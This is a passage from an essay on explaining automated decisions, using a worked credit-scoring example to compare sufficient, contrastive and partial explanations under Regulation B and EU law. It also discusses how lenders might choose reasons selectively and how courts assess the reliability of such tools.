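| Payment history | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Debt | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Time in job | 20 | 5 | 20 |
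| Time at address | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Maya scores 35, so the lender refuses. Her missed payment and her high debt are each a sufficient reason, because with either one she would score only 70 even if everything else were in her favour. Each reason is a single fact, so neither contains anything superfluous. Each guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are, which gives it a β of 1, so a lender that names either one is telling the truth.

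Now suppose that the lender names only the missed payment, and Maya proves that it was her bank's mistake. Her position changes as follows:

| What changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history corrected | 65 | Refused |
| Debt reduced | 65 | Refused |
| Both | 95 | Approved |

Maya has fixed the only problem the lender gave as a reason, and the lender still refuses. Requiring a more robust explanation would not have helped her, because the one she received already held in every possible case. She needed the contrastive explanation, which is the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision. In her case, those facts are her payment history and her debt together.

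The CJEU's suggestion about varying a person's data leads to this answer only if the lender varies facts in combination. If it varies them one at a time, it will truthfully report that neither a clean payment history alone nor lower debt alone would have changed the result. Maya might conclude that neither mattered. The but-for test fails in the same way in the forest fire example.

A useful notice would need only two sentences: "Your missed payment and your high debt were each enough for us to refuse. We would have approved your application if both had been different, but not if only one had." This advice may no longer hold when the applicant applies again, because the lender may have replaced its scoring system by then.

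### When a partial explanation misleads

Maya's recent move is a much worse reason, although it scores well as a partial explanation. If each of the other three facts is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, the lender refuses seven out of eight applicants who have recently moved, so "short time at address" has a β of 0.875. But a longer time at her address would not have helped Maya. The lender would approve her if her payment history and debt were both favourable and refuse her otherwise, however long she had lived there.

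The high β mostly reflects how often this lender refuses people. It refuses 81% of all applicants under the same assumptions, and a recent move raises that rate by only about six percentage points. The other score, α, is a better warning. It is 4/7 because time at address contributes to a refusal only for people who also have a short time in their job. But α is an average too, and Maya has been in her job for years, so her time at address did not contribute to her refusal. If the lender gave her this reason, it would be naming a fact that it scored, as Regulation B requires, but not a principal reason for refusing her.

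The choice of masking value can make the explanation even less informative. If masking a fact means giving it no points, the lender refuses even a blank application, so the explanation of every refusal is the empty set. The same can happen with the label "no tumour".

Regulation B's commentary avoids these problems by comparing applicants with one another, but the choice of comparison group raises a familiar difficulty again. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons. The first selects the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Everyone this lender approves has a clean payment history and low debt, so Maya scores 30 points below that average on each and at most 5 points below it on her address. The method correctly selects payment history and debt.

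The second method compares her with the average for all applicants. Suppose half of them have a clean payment history, only 10% have low debt and 90% have been at their address for a long time. The averages are then 25 points for payment history, 3 for debt and 9.5 for address, and Maya falls short by 15, 3 and 4.5 points respectively. A lender that names two reasons would choose payment history and address. It would leave out her debt, which was enough to have her application rejected, only because nearly all the other applicants have high debt too.

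Leaving out debt would probably break the separate rule against omitting a principal reason. But Maya could not detect the omission from the notice, and the commentary does not require the lender to disclose which method it used.

### Reasons chosen by an interested party

A lender may also have a motive for choosing one true reason over another. Suppose the figure for Maya's debt comes from the lender's own unreliable records, while the missed payment is real. If the lender names only the missed payment, Maya can't dispute it, and she never learns that the debt figure was wrong.

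In 2022 Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued that post-hoc explanations are weak evidence in situations like this, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. A complex model usually has no single correct explanation against which to check the one given. The party that controls the model also chooses the tool and its settings, so it can generate several explanations and provide the most convenient one. With image classifiers, it may only need to run the tool again to get a different explanation, since most images have more than one minimal sufficient set.

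The best reply is that a claim of sufficiency can be tested. If Maya's lender claimed that her recent move was enough by itself for a refusal, one run of the scoring system with the other facts in her favour would disprove it, because the result is 95 points and an approval. Someone who disputes a ranking from LIME or SHAP has no test as simple as this. So although an interested party can choose which of the true sufficient reasons to give, anyone with access to the model can expose a false one.

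This reply answers the worry about invented reasons better than the worry about selected ones. It is harder for the lender to select a convenient reason if it must report every minimal sufficient reason, or the contrastive explanation, instead of one reason of its choice. With four yes-or-no facts, a program can check all 16 combinations immediately, and with 20 facts, a fast scoring system can still check all of the million or so combinations. The pixels of a scan have far too many combinations to check, so the most anyone can do is fix the search method and the backgrounds in advance, preferably by letting the other side or a regulator choose them.

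Access is the harder problem, because applicants can't run the lender's model. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could partly solve this, since a regulator or court that receives the protected information could run the tests or appoint an expert to run them. A sceptic could answer that anyone with that much access has little need of the company's explanation and should examine the decision directly, for example by testing whether the model treats men and women differently.

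Even without access to the model, 500 applicants who compare their refusals may find that correcting the stated reason rarely leads to an approval, which none of them could discover alone. According to A&O Shearman, European consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since July 2026.

### Disclosing the method and its error rate

Courts have long dealt with evidence from interested parties, partly by examining the method behind it. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges have also considered whether a method has been tested and what its known or potential error rate is.

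In August 2025 a committee of the federal courts published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, except the output of simple scientific instruments. Under the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027. If a lender offered a tool's output to prove why it had refused an applicant, the court could ask how the tool works and how often it is wrong, but the rule would not create a right to an explanation.

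Liput similarly advises mortgage lenders to document how they turn a model's output into reasons, so that reviewers can validate the reasoning independently. For a partial explanation, the record would need to include the model version, the search method, the contexts tested and the number of failures. It could also report how often repeated runs gave the same reason.

A single "error rate" could still confuse a court, because it might refer to how often the model approves bad loans, how often the tool changes its answer, or how often the reason applies but the applicant isn't refused. Only the last is 1 − β. For "short time at address" it is one in eight, a figure that describes other applicants who had recently moved. A judge might wrongly infer from it a seven in eight chance that Maya's move was why the lender refused her, when in her case the move made no difference.
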